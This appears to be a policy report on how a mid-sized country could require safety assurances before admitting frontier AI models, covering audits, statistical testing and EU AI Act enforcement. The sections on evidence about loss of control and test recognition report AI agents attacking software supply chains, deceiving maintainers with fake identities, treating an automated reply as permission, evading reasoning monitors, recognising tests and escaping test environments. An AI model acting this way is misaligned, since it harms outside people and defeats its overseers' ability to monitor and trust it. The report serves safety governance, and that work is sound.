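The leaders of the G7 met at Evian, France, a few days after the order. According to Newsday (2026), the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but criticised the order as "strictly nationalist". He pleaded with the United States not to keep the best models to itself, warned that American AI companies could lose value if they switched off access, and promised more money for French AI. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reports that the leaders discussed letting "trusted partners" use the most advanced models.

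Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, called the order "another wake-up call" for Europe. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) compares the reaction to the distrust of American technology that followed Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about US surveillance. He counts about 46 governments funding about 135 projects to build their own AI.

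These reactions make a threat to refuse American models less believable. The allies were already looking for ways to regain access only days after losing two models. A developer that saw this would doubt that the same governments would voluntarily give up its models for a year. But a planned refusal would be less disruptive than a sudden cut-off, since firms would have time to switch.

In the long run, the order might make such threats more believable. Woodward and Rogoyski compare it to American control of the satellite navigation system GPS. The possibility that the United States could deny the signal in a crisis was enough to make Europe build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. If the new national AI projects produced good models, countries would lose less by refusing American ones. But many of these projects depend on the suppliers they are meant to replace. The National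 Law Review notes that the United Arab Emirates built its K2 Think model on Alibaba's Qwen, and that Singapore's main model moved to a Qwen base.

### Access first or safety first

Leicht thinks that middle powers should put access to AI first. He argues that companies with slightly worse AI may lose to foreign competitors, that governments may be overwhelmed by AI-written legal challenges and filings, and that attackers will get near-frontier models through theft, jailbreaks or open weights whatever a government does. He considers it very unlikely that middle powers could build frontier models themselves, so he thinks they should sign long-term agreements with several American developers to protect themselves against price rises, shortages and cut-offs. On this view, a country that refused AI systems would be giving up access it should be trying to secure.

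Forethought also gives priority to access, but proposes harsher ways of securing it. Middle powers would host data centres, invest in AI companies and use as much frontier AI as possible, so that cutting them off became expensive. If the United States still denied them access, they would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Forethought suggests that middle powers could also use this leverage to press for a pause in AI development. But it thinks the United States might refuse, because a pause would have large downsides if the risk of misaligned AI was low.

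Trager and colleagues' 2023 proposal makes access to markets conditional on safety oversight. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) gives this approach some support by stating that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave, but it offers no examples. It also warns that regulation without independent capability only manages a country's dependence, and predicts that the US will react to joint efforts by middle powers, possibly with licence conditions on advanced chips.

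Heavy use of a model helps a government that wants to discourage a cut-off more than one that wants to threaten a refusal. The more Country A uses Model S, the more the developer would lose by leaving, as Forethought hopes. But Country A would also lose more by refusing the model, and its loss could grow faster than the developer's once hospitals and ministries had built their work around it. Country A could limit this problem by requiring public bodies to use software that lets them switch between models, which Leicht recommends as a protection against price rises.

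Leicht's security argument is strongest against refusals meant to stop misuse, because attackers may have similar models anyway. It is weaker if Model S gives attackers much more help with biological weapons than any other model they could obtain, or if the government mainly fears that an agent will escape its operators' control inside a hospital or power company.

A government could pursue both aims in one negotiation. The long-term agreements that Leicht favours could include safety terms, such as outside testing and prompt reports of break-ins, in exchange for several years of predictable sales. The developer would then have a valuable contract to lose, and Country A would have a supplier legally bound to keep serving it unless the American government intervened. The developer's decision would depend heavily on the cost of the safety terms, which Country A can control much more easily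 than the size of its market.

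## Setting the assurance that would lift the refusal

If Country A wants the developer of Model S to meet its demand, it has to set out in writing which models need an assurance, what the assurance has to show, who checks it and when it expires. These choices largely determine the cost of complying, and therefore whether the developer stays.

### Which models need an assurance

Most laws cover models based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that American state bills often combine a high compute threshold with a threshold for training cost or revenue. The European Union has a lower compute threshold and can also designate models below it.

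Compute is a convenient measure because the developer knows the figure before release and nobody has to test anything, but it is a rough guide to danger. *Certified Safe* relies on a compute threshold and lists as one of the main difficulties that the threshold might catch many safe models. A fixed threshold will also eventually miss models as dangerous as those it used to catch, because as training methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with less compute each year.

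A revenue threshold spares start-ups, but it suits Model S much better than Model W, whose developer may earn almost nothing from it.

Measured capability tracks the danger most closely, but someone has to test a model to find out whether the rule covers it, and a test shows only the least the model can do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted route for an attacker, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI thinks a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results further. A model that scores just below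 a capability threshold in a government test might therefore exceed it when a determined user runs it.

Naming individual models is the quickest method. The American order of 12 June named Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But a list of names goes out of date whenever a developer releases a successor.

Country A could combine these methods. Every model above a compute threshold would need an assurance, and the government could also require one for other models, such as Model W, if tests or incidents gave it a reason. A model's measured capability would then determine how much evidence its developer had to provide.

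The rule also has to define the harm. All the American bills in CSIS's comparison cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and most cover loss of control. They define a catastrophe as an event that causes more than 50 to 100 deaths, depending on the bill, or more than a billion dollars in damage. An assurance also needs a limit on how likely such an event may be, which these thresholds don't provide.

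### Assessing the model, the developer or the state

A government can assess a model by testing it. Testing works fairly well for CBRN weapons, because the danger lies mostly in the answers users get, but less well for loss of control. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI, information security and the way it makes safety decisions. Such an audit would also cover unreleased models like the one in the Medicare breach.

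Trager and colleagues would go further and have an international body certify whole states. This would save Country A the most work, but other states would have to agree to it first. Country A therefore needs tests of Model S and an audit of its developer.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for AI audits. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a particular system. At the highest, they can rule out that the company has deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, the best of current practice, for frontier AI in general, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so a government that demanded them today would in effect ban every frontier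 model.

### Who checks, and what happens while they do

CSIS reports that New York and California removed the requirement for outside checks from their bills before passing them, while Illinois kept it. Country A's demand would therefore add less to the costs of a developer that already had to hire an auditor for Illinois.

The assessors could be private firms or civil servants. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines OpenAI's June 2026 plan for American regulation, which relies on private firms for yearly audits. Khan thinks a government body might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers to assess. The plan also requires a government evaluation before release, but the evaluator could not block a model, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed a deadline. Anthropic's rival plan would let the government block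 or reverse a release.

An import refusal reverses the default in OpenAI's plan. Model S stays off the market until Country A accepts its file, so the developer loses sales during any delay and has a reason to cooperate. But an understaffed assessor could keep a harmless model out of hospitals for months. A deadline would limit this, but it has to allow enough time for the review. A 1938 law gave American drug regulators only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, according to *Certified Safe*, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962.

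### Evidence about CBRN weapons

Expert-graded tests are the cheapest source of evidence. Specialists set problems in, say, virology and compare the model's answers with those of human experts. Models do very well on tests of knowledge, and AISI found that they outperform PhD-level researchers in biology and chemistry, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. A poor score would be fairly good evidence that a model gives little help with a weapon, but a high score doesn't show whether a novice could turn the answers into a working experiment.

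Researchers find that out by measuring *uplift*, the difference AI makes to what people can do. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned half to use only the internet and half to also use leading AI models, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group.

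This is less reassuring than it looks, because so few people finished that the data would fit AI having cut the success rate to a quarter of what it would have been or having multiplied it by 2.6. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. By the standard formula, a trial would need roughly 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10%.

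The help also varied by task. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just small enough that it could be due to chance. In molecular cloning, the models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and reagents. This variation may explain why AISI also concluded that models help non-experts succeed at laboratory work they couldn't do before.

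Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. The trial tested models from mid-2025 and its results appeared in February 2026, so a government that insisted on a human trial for each model would always be judging old ones. It could use expert-graded tests to compare new models with those in the trial. If Model S scored about the same, Country A could treat the trial's results as some evidence about Model S. If it scored much higher, the developer would have to pay for a new trial or show that its safeguards worked.

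Safeguards are easier to test than uplift. UK AISI's testers bypassed the safeguards of every system they examined, but the time it took them to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. By February 2026, AISI had an automated technique that generated such jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. Since no developer can honestly promise that its filter always works, it can instead promise that a skilled team would need a certain number of hours to get past it, which an outside team can check.

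Developers also set capability thresholds and promise stronger safeguards for models that cross them. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "critical" threshold for hacking after the model escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer. Reaching that threshold required safeguards against malicious users and against unauthorised actions by the model itself. Country A could adopt a developer's CBRN threshold as its definition of the danger. But the developer writes the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the model has crossed it, so the result becomes an assurance only when someone else has checked it.

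### Evidence about loss of control

For loss of control, the most direct evidence comes from tests that give a model an opportunity to misbehave. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OpenAI's models would attack outsiders to solve difficult hacking exercises with a defined target. Previous attempts had failed, and the internet seemed to be open by accident. Another AI model simulated the computers and the internet, so the tested model could not cause real damage.

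In tests reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra carried out a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that the target uses, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Some attacks deceived the software's maintainers with fake identities. In the ten scenarios that provoked the most attacks, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs. It received only an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, and it treated this as consent in 44% of runs.

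When Souly and colleagues made the instructions clearer by adding that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, full attacks in these ten scenarios fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. They had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, which would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. The 29.2% therefore measures the model's tendencies in a tempting situation, and the public product would probably attack much less often.

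OpenAI says that in its own alignment tests, Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both results could be right, because the tests cover different situations. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI described the simulated attacks in its system card, the technical document that accompanies a model, but left them out of its launch announcement. Country A should ask for the complete results of all outside tests.

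### Safety cases

Test results need an argument that connects them to the conclusion that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A *safety case* is that argument in writing, with evidence for each step and a list of its assumptions. AISI published an example for misuse safeguards in May 2025.

A developer can argue that its model is incapable of the harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that the model would not attempt it. Incapability is the simplest argument, but developers can no longer make it as their models improve. Arguing that the model would not attempt harm is hard to support because, as Khan notes, there is no accepted way to measure loss of control. A safety case for a capable agent therefore has to rest mostly on safeguards.

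*Certified Safe* adds a procedure for choosing the evidence. While the developer is still training the model, the regulator lists the requirements for approval and the developer proposes an experiment for each. This makes it harder for the developer to pick whichever tests the model passes. The list also has to include the right dangers. In 1937, an American company checked a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity, and the medicine killed more than 100 people.

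### An assurance file for Model S

The file below applies these ideas to Model S. The levels are invented, since governments have not agreed on any.

| Claim | Evidence | Assessor | Approval lapses if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model S gives novices little more help with a biological weapon than the internet does. | Expert-graded tests with the filters off, compared with the models in Hong and colleagues' trial | Government institute | A new version scores much higher. |
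| A skilled team needs at least 40 hours to get past the filters. | Timed attempts by outside testers | Government institute | Someone finds a much faster way. |
| Model S does not attack outsiders when it works as an agent. | 300 varied trials without an attack | Government institute | It attacks someone, in a test or in use. |
| If it did attack, the developer would detect and stop it within an hour. | Trials in which testers tell the model to misbehave | Private auditor | The developer weakens its monitoring. |
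| The developer isolates its own hacking tests and reports break-ins within three days. | Level 2 audit of the company | Private auditor | A report is late or missing. |

The second claim matters most if the first one fails. A developer whose model gave novices a lot of help could still get approval, but Country A would then require more than 40 hours.

Even without any of these events, approval would end after a year. Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as management, and extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents. Country A would have to define "serious" in advance. Khan points out that the United States passed a law on reporting critical cyber incidents in 2022 and four years later still hadn't settled which incidents it covered. Country A would also need a transition period for hospitals and other users, because a government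 that couldn't withdraw an approval without seriously disrupting them would have little control over the developer after granting it.

### What 300 clean trials show

The third claim in the file rests on 300 trials without an attack, which sounds like a lot. Suppose that Model S attacks with probability p in each trial and that the trials are independent. The probability of seeing no attack in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

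(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the trials cannot show that.

If people in Country A used Model S a million times a day, a failure rate of 1% would mean 10,000 failures a day. The assessor would need three million trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that there would be fewer than one failure a day. Those trials would cost about $500 million at $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy. Simpler trials would be much cheaper but less like the situations in which agents do serious damage.

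The figure of 10,000 failures a day is too pessimistic if the trials are more tempting than ordinary use, as they should be. If only one use in 10,000 resembles the trials, a million daily uses include 100 such cases, and a 1% failure rate means one failure a day. Country A would need evidence for the one-in-10,000 ratio, though, and neither estimate covers dangerous situations that nobody thought to test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) accepts this limit for the company's own tests, stating that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

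The trials may also provide less information than their number suggests. Souly and colleagues ran each scenario five times. If a model behaved perfectly in 500 runs of 100 scenarios, the formula would give an upper bound of 0.6%. Runs of the same scenario resemble one another, however, and if the five runs of each scenario counted as one, the bound would be 3%. Refusals can also inflate the number of trials. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four models, but two of the models frequently refused to take part in some of the work. A run in which the model declines the task shows little about how it would carry the task out.

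A few trials are much better for exposing bad models than for clearing good ones. A model that attacked in 29.2% of runs would have about a 3% chance of completing ten independent trials without an attack. Country A could therefore reject the worst models cheaply and spend most of its money testing the rest.

The developer can support a stronger claim than 1% by adding a second safeguard. If Model S attacks in at most 1% of cases and its monitor misses at most 1% of attacks, undetected attacks occur in at most one case in 10,000. But this multiplication works only if the 1% miss rate holds for the attacks the model actually makes, which may not be true. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often justified attacks with false statements that its targets were simulated. According to Anthropic, its monitor would probably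 have missed an earlier attack because the model's reasoning made the attack look acceptable. Country A should therefore ask for at least one safeguard that works regardless of the model's reasoning, such as blocking an agent's access to most of the internet.

### Models that recognise tests

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Järviniemi and colleagues ran a simulation like the one for GPT-6 Astra on eight models. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, while two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in 0.3% and 0%. But the later models were also much more likely to recognise that their behaviour was being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of the test.

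Asking a model what it would do is no substitute for observing its behaviour. In July 2026, during a hacking exercise at AISI, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real person's software project and created fake accounts to pressure that person to accept it. Järviniemi and colleagues later replayed this situation in simulation, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested the target was a real person. Mythos 5 increasingly acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm someone real, but it still attacked in every run they observed when they let it continue the task.

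They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model said its surroundings were simulated, because Mythos 5 also said this about a real person. For good behaviour, the remedies are to make tests more realistic and to record how often the model suspected it was being tested. An assessor could then give good behaviour less weight if the model had recognised the test. This requires access to the model's written reasoning, which may become less informative. OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade its monitoring of their reasoning when testers told them to.

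### Changes after approval

A file describes one version of a model, but developers keep changing their products. On AISI's supply-chain test, each new OpenAI model attacked more often than the last, so approval of GPT-5.5 would have been a poor reason to admit GPT-6 Astra.

Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit finding list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. For Model S, the approval should cover the filters, the standard instructions and the surrounding software as well as the weights, because better software can make the same model more capable. Requiring a full review for every small correction would discourage the developer from fixing faults. The developer could instead notify the assessor of small changes and rerun automated tests, with a full review only for a new model or a large rise in capability.

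### Open weights

Most of the file does not work for Model W, because it relies on safeguards that users can remove. To find out what the model can do without them, the assessor should switch them off, train the model further on relevant material and give it good supporting software, as a capable attacker would.

Country A also can't recall the copies if it changes its mind, and later users will have better software and more computing power than the assessor did. An approval therefore needs a wider margin of safety than one for Model S, perhaps a capability threshold well below the level that would worry the government. This would keep out some harmless open models, which would hurt universities and small firms that can't afford the alternatives. In August 2025, AISI described managing the risks of open-weight models as an area with open problems.

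### Assessors who depend on developers

A private auditor has a reason to be lenient if its client can hire someone else next year. Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose their financial ties, standardise their contracts so that companies can't shop around for a favourable one, and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditors and developers. They also want a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on their clients. For example, developers could pay a fee to Country A, which would then choose the auditor.

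Government institutes depend on developers in another way, for access to their models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as voluntary, so a developer annoyed by a critical result could presumably end them. AISI has nevertheless published damaging findings about both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Developers' influence over the test methods may be harder to notice. Khan observes that under OpenAI's plan for American regulation, CAISI would develop its tests with the companies it assesses. Country A could reduce both kinds of dependence by making access a legal condition of sale and letting the assessor choose the tests.

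### States without testing capacity

Few middle powers could carry out this programme themselves, because it takes rare skills and a lot of time. CAISI's specialists first thought that two flaws they had found in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent were useless to an attacker. After further analysis, they combined the flaws with another technique into an attack that succeeded about half the time. A less experienced team might have stopped at the first conclusion.

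A new institute would also need good containment. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI tests models with open internet access and some filters disabled, and its security team discovered the July attack after noticing unusual data transfers out of the research systems.

Country A could instead accept results from AISI or CAISI, or share the cost of an institute with other middle powers. But CAISI belongs to a government that CSIS describes as determined to win the global AI race, so Country A might want a second opinion on American models. AISI's trends report deliberately makes no policy recommendations, leaving Country A to decide what level of danger is acceptable.

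A small staff could still do part of the work by checking that the file covers the version on sale, that incident reports arrive on time and that local hospitals have not given the model more access than the safety case assumed. These checks don't require a laboratory, and foreign assessors would be badly placed to do them.

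## Using the European Union's power to take a model off the market

Country A's demands would achieve little without a law that lets a regulator act when a developer fails to meet them. The European Union has the most developed law of this kind, the AI Act. It allows the European Commission to demand evidence from a foreign developer, test the model and ultimately have it taken off the market in all 27 member states.

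The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities deal with most other AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). If Country A belonged to the EU, it would therefore have to persuade the Commission to act against Model S. If it were outside the EU, it could copy the law or use the Commission's findings.

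### How a foreign developer comes under the Act

The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Article 2, reproduced with the amendments of July 2026 in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A company places a model on the market when it first makes the model available there, and the European Commission counts free models as well as paid ones. The Act therefore covers Model S, because its developer sells access in Europe, and Model W, because Europeans can download it.

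Stricter duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, the risk that a highly capable model causes large-scale harm in the EU. Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model is an exception. Suppose Models S and W are both above the threshold.

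A developer outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative inside it (Article 54). The representative keeps the model's documentation and answers the AI Office's questions. A representative that has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act must resign and tell the AI Office why.

Article 53 requires developers to document their models, inform companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds duties to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against intruders. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that an open licence does not exempt a developer from these extra duties. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

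A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, provides the details. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. The safety chapter names four systemic risks that signatories must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. According to Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Global AI Governance Overview*, signatories set criteria for acceptable risk and give independent evaluators access to the model. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model. The developer therefore makes the initial decision on whether its model is safe enough to sell, using criteria it wrote itself.

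The Act may not guarantee safety assurances from developers that have not signed the code. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen described testing by outside experts as an obligation under the Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, mention internal and external testing as alternatives, so a developer could argue that its own tests were enough.

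### From an alert to a withdrawal

The Commission can take increasingly severe steps, though it does not have to take all of them. The process can begin with a warning from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts (Verdict, *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*). Article 90 of the AI Act allows the panel to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk to the EU (European Commission, online edition of the Act). The alert must set out the facts and the reasons. At least a simple majority of the panel must approve it (SpringLex, *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, 2025).

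The Commission can send a request for information under Article 91 with or without an alert. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the developer's answers are not enough to judge compliance, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators ask for the model's weights, its source code, the servers that host it and any access the developer's own employees have. They can also require the developer to switch off logs that would record the evaluators' activity. If the Commission hires outside experts,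 it has to consider their contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. These powers would give Country A's assessors nearly everything they needed to test Model S.

If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can request measures to reduce it under Article 93. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A restriction might limit the model to certain customers. For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as stopping further supply, and recall as getting back or disabling what users already have. The terms presumably mean the same for models. Article 93 does not expressly require an evaluation before a withdrawal, but without one the Commission might struggle to defend its decision in court.

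The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer before requesting any of these measures. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the promise legally binding and close the matter, which suits a government that wants to negotiate.

### Fines and the developer's rights

A developer that ignores a request to withdraw its model risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a developer that breaks the Act's other rules for models, misleads the Commission or denies it access to the model.

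For a fast-growing company, the maximum fine depends heavily on the year it is imposed. Anthropic's 2025 revenue would limit a fine imposed in 2026 to about 138 million dollars. If its sales in the second half of 2026 only match the pace of the second quarter, its 2026 revenue will be about 39.5 billion dollars, and the maximum fine in 2027 will be nearly 1.2 billion.

A recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product checks. Under that law, an authority has to explain its decision and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond beforehand, except in urgent cases. Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to share its preliminary findings and the documents it relied on, and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A developer can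 also challenge a withdrawal in court, but suing does not automatically suspend the withdrawal.

The Commission can act much faster in an emergency. Under the implementing regulation, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence supports, at first sight, the conclusion that the developer broke the Act. A developer might challenge this power because Articles 90 to 93 of the Act don't mention interim orders.

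### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission began influencing model releases before it gained its enforcement powers. According to *Top 10 enforcement patterns in AI regulation* (Sun, 2026), when Anthropic disclosed its Mythos model in April 2026, the Commission relied on developers' existing cybersecurity duties and supported a staged release. A staged release resembles a restriction under Article 93, but the Commission did not have to order it.

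The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler is a lawyer who represents developers, so he may have seen the requests himself. One group of questions covered safety, outside evaluations and monitoring of models in use. The other covered copyright and training data and went to more than 30 companies. Arab48 reports that Chinese developers also received requests.

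In September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about its agents' posts on the German wiki. According to Cornelißen, a spokesman would not say when the report arrived, although the Act requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency was also testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that the Commission also wanted to know about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

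Some journalists had described the Commission's questions in October as an investigation. But on 9 November, Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that requests for information always come first and that investigations were also possible. By early December, there was no public report of a qualified alert, an evaluation under Article 92, a request to withdraw a model, or a fine.

This caution is partly deliberate. The AI Office regards informal technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice" and may use its formal powers if those discussions are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more orders to correct problems than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until someone proves it complies could hurt more than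 a fine, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

### How long it would take to withdraw Model S

Suppose the developer of Model S has done its own tests but won't let outsiders check them, and the Commission fears the model could help a novice make a pathogen. The Commission has never gone through all the steps in this process, so the durations below are rough estimates.

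| Step | Estimated time | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Request and study information | 3 to 5 months | The August requests were still under analysis 11 weeks later. |
| Consult the Board and obtain access | 1 to 2 months | The developer has to set up secure access. |
| Evaluate the model | 2 to 4 months | Experts need time for tests with and without safeguards. |
| Negotiate and check safety measures | 2 to 4 months | The developer may propose several fixes. |
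| Hear the developer and decide | 1 to 2 months | The developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond. |

A withdrawal would take about 9 to 17 months in total. If the Commission skipped the negotiations and the evaluators worked quickly, the process might take six or seven. An interim order might take only days or weeks. The Commission would first need initial evidence of an infringement, such as a false incident report or the lack of any serious evaluation, and the lack of an outside check might not be enough.

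Europeans could keep using Model S throughout the ordinary procedure, so the developer would have much less reason to hurry than under Country A's import refusal.

The developer might also replace Model S before the Commission finished (OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 Astra in roughly half a year). The Commission might then have to repeat the most important tests. Binding commitments could avoid some of this delay if they covered how the developer tests and monitors all its models.

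### Recalling Model W

The Commission could take the same steps against Model W, and giving the weights away would be no defence for the developer. An evaluation might be easier because the weights are public. But safeguards added at the Commission's request would have little effect on copies whose users can remove them, and a withdrawal would stop only future downloads from the developer.

A recall would fail for most existing copies, because the developer cannot switch them off. The developer could publish a warning and ask known users to delete the model, but Article 93 applies to the company that provides the model, so the request alone would not oblige users to delete it. The Commission would need other laws to stop websites from offering the weights.

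Delay therefore does more lasting damage with Model W than with Model S. If Europeans downloaded Model W 20,000 times a month, a procedure of 9 to 17 months would leave them with between 180,000 and 340,000 copies. Withdrawing the model would not remove those copies, whereas access to Model S would end when its developer closed the service. The Commission could do much more about Model W by examining it before release. It might get some warning, since the developer has to notify the Commission once it knows that the model will cross the compute threshold.

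### Models that developers use before release

The Hugging Face intrusion showed that the Act may not cover tests of unreleased models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this problem in October, and Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts think the Act does not apply to the escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic. However, the exclusion for testing does not cover tests under real-world conditions.

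A Commission official replied that it would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened in the Hugging Face case. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, this broad reading could lead to the first legal battles with developers. Virkkunen has also said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

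The Commission's reading makes sense as policy, since an escaped agent can do as much damage as one that someone bought. But it fits the Act's text badly, because a company places a model on the market by supplying it, and OpenAI did not supply anything when its agents broke into Hugging Face. The Commission has a better case for asking how such incidents affect the models OpenAI already sells in Europe. Even if the courts accepted the official's argument, the Act would begin to apply only after an escape, so it could not require better isolation beforehand.

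Virkkunen acknowledged that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and that developers sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complained that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

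Insiders could fill part of this gap, because the AI Office has a tool through which developers' employees and contractors can report problems anonymously. Companies that build products on a model can also complain about its developer under Article 89. The general complaints tool does not cover developers' duties under Articles 53 to 55, so an ordinary customer who suspected a problem with Model S could not use it.

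### Developers that ignore the Commission

No company has yet openly defied the Commission over these duties. Virkkunen said all the companies had answered the August requests. But a developer loses much less by answering questions than by giving up its European sales.

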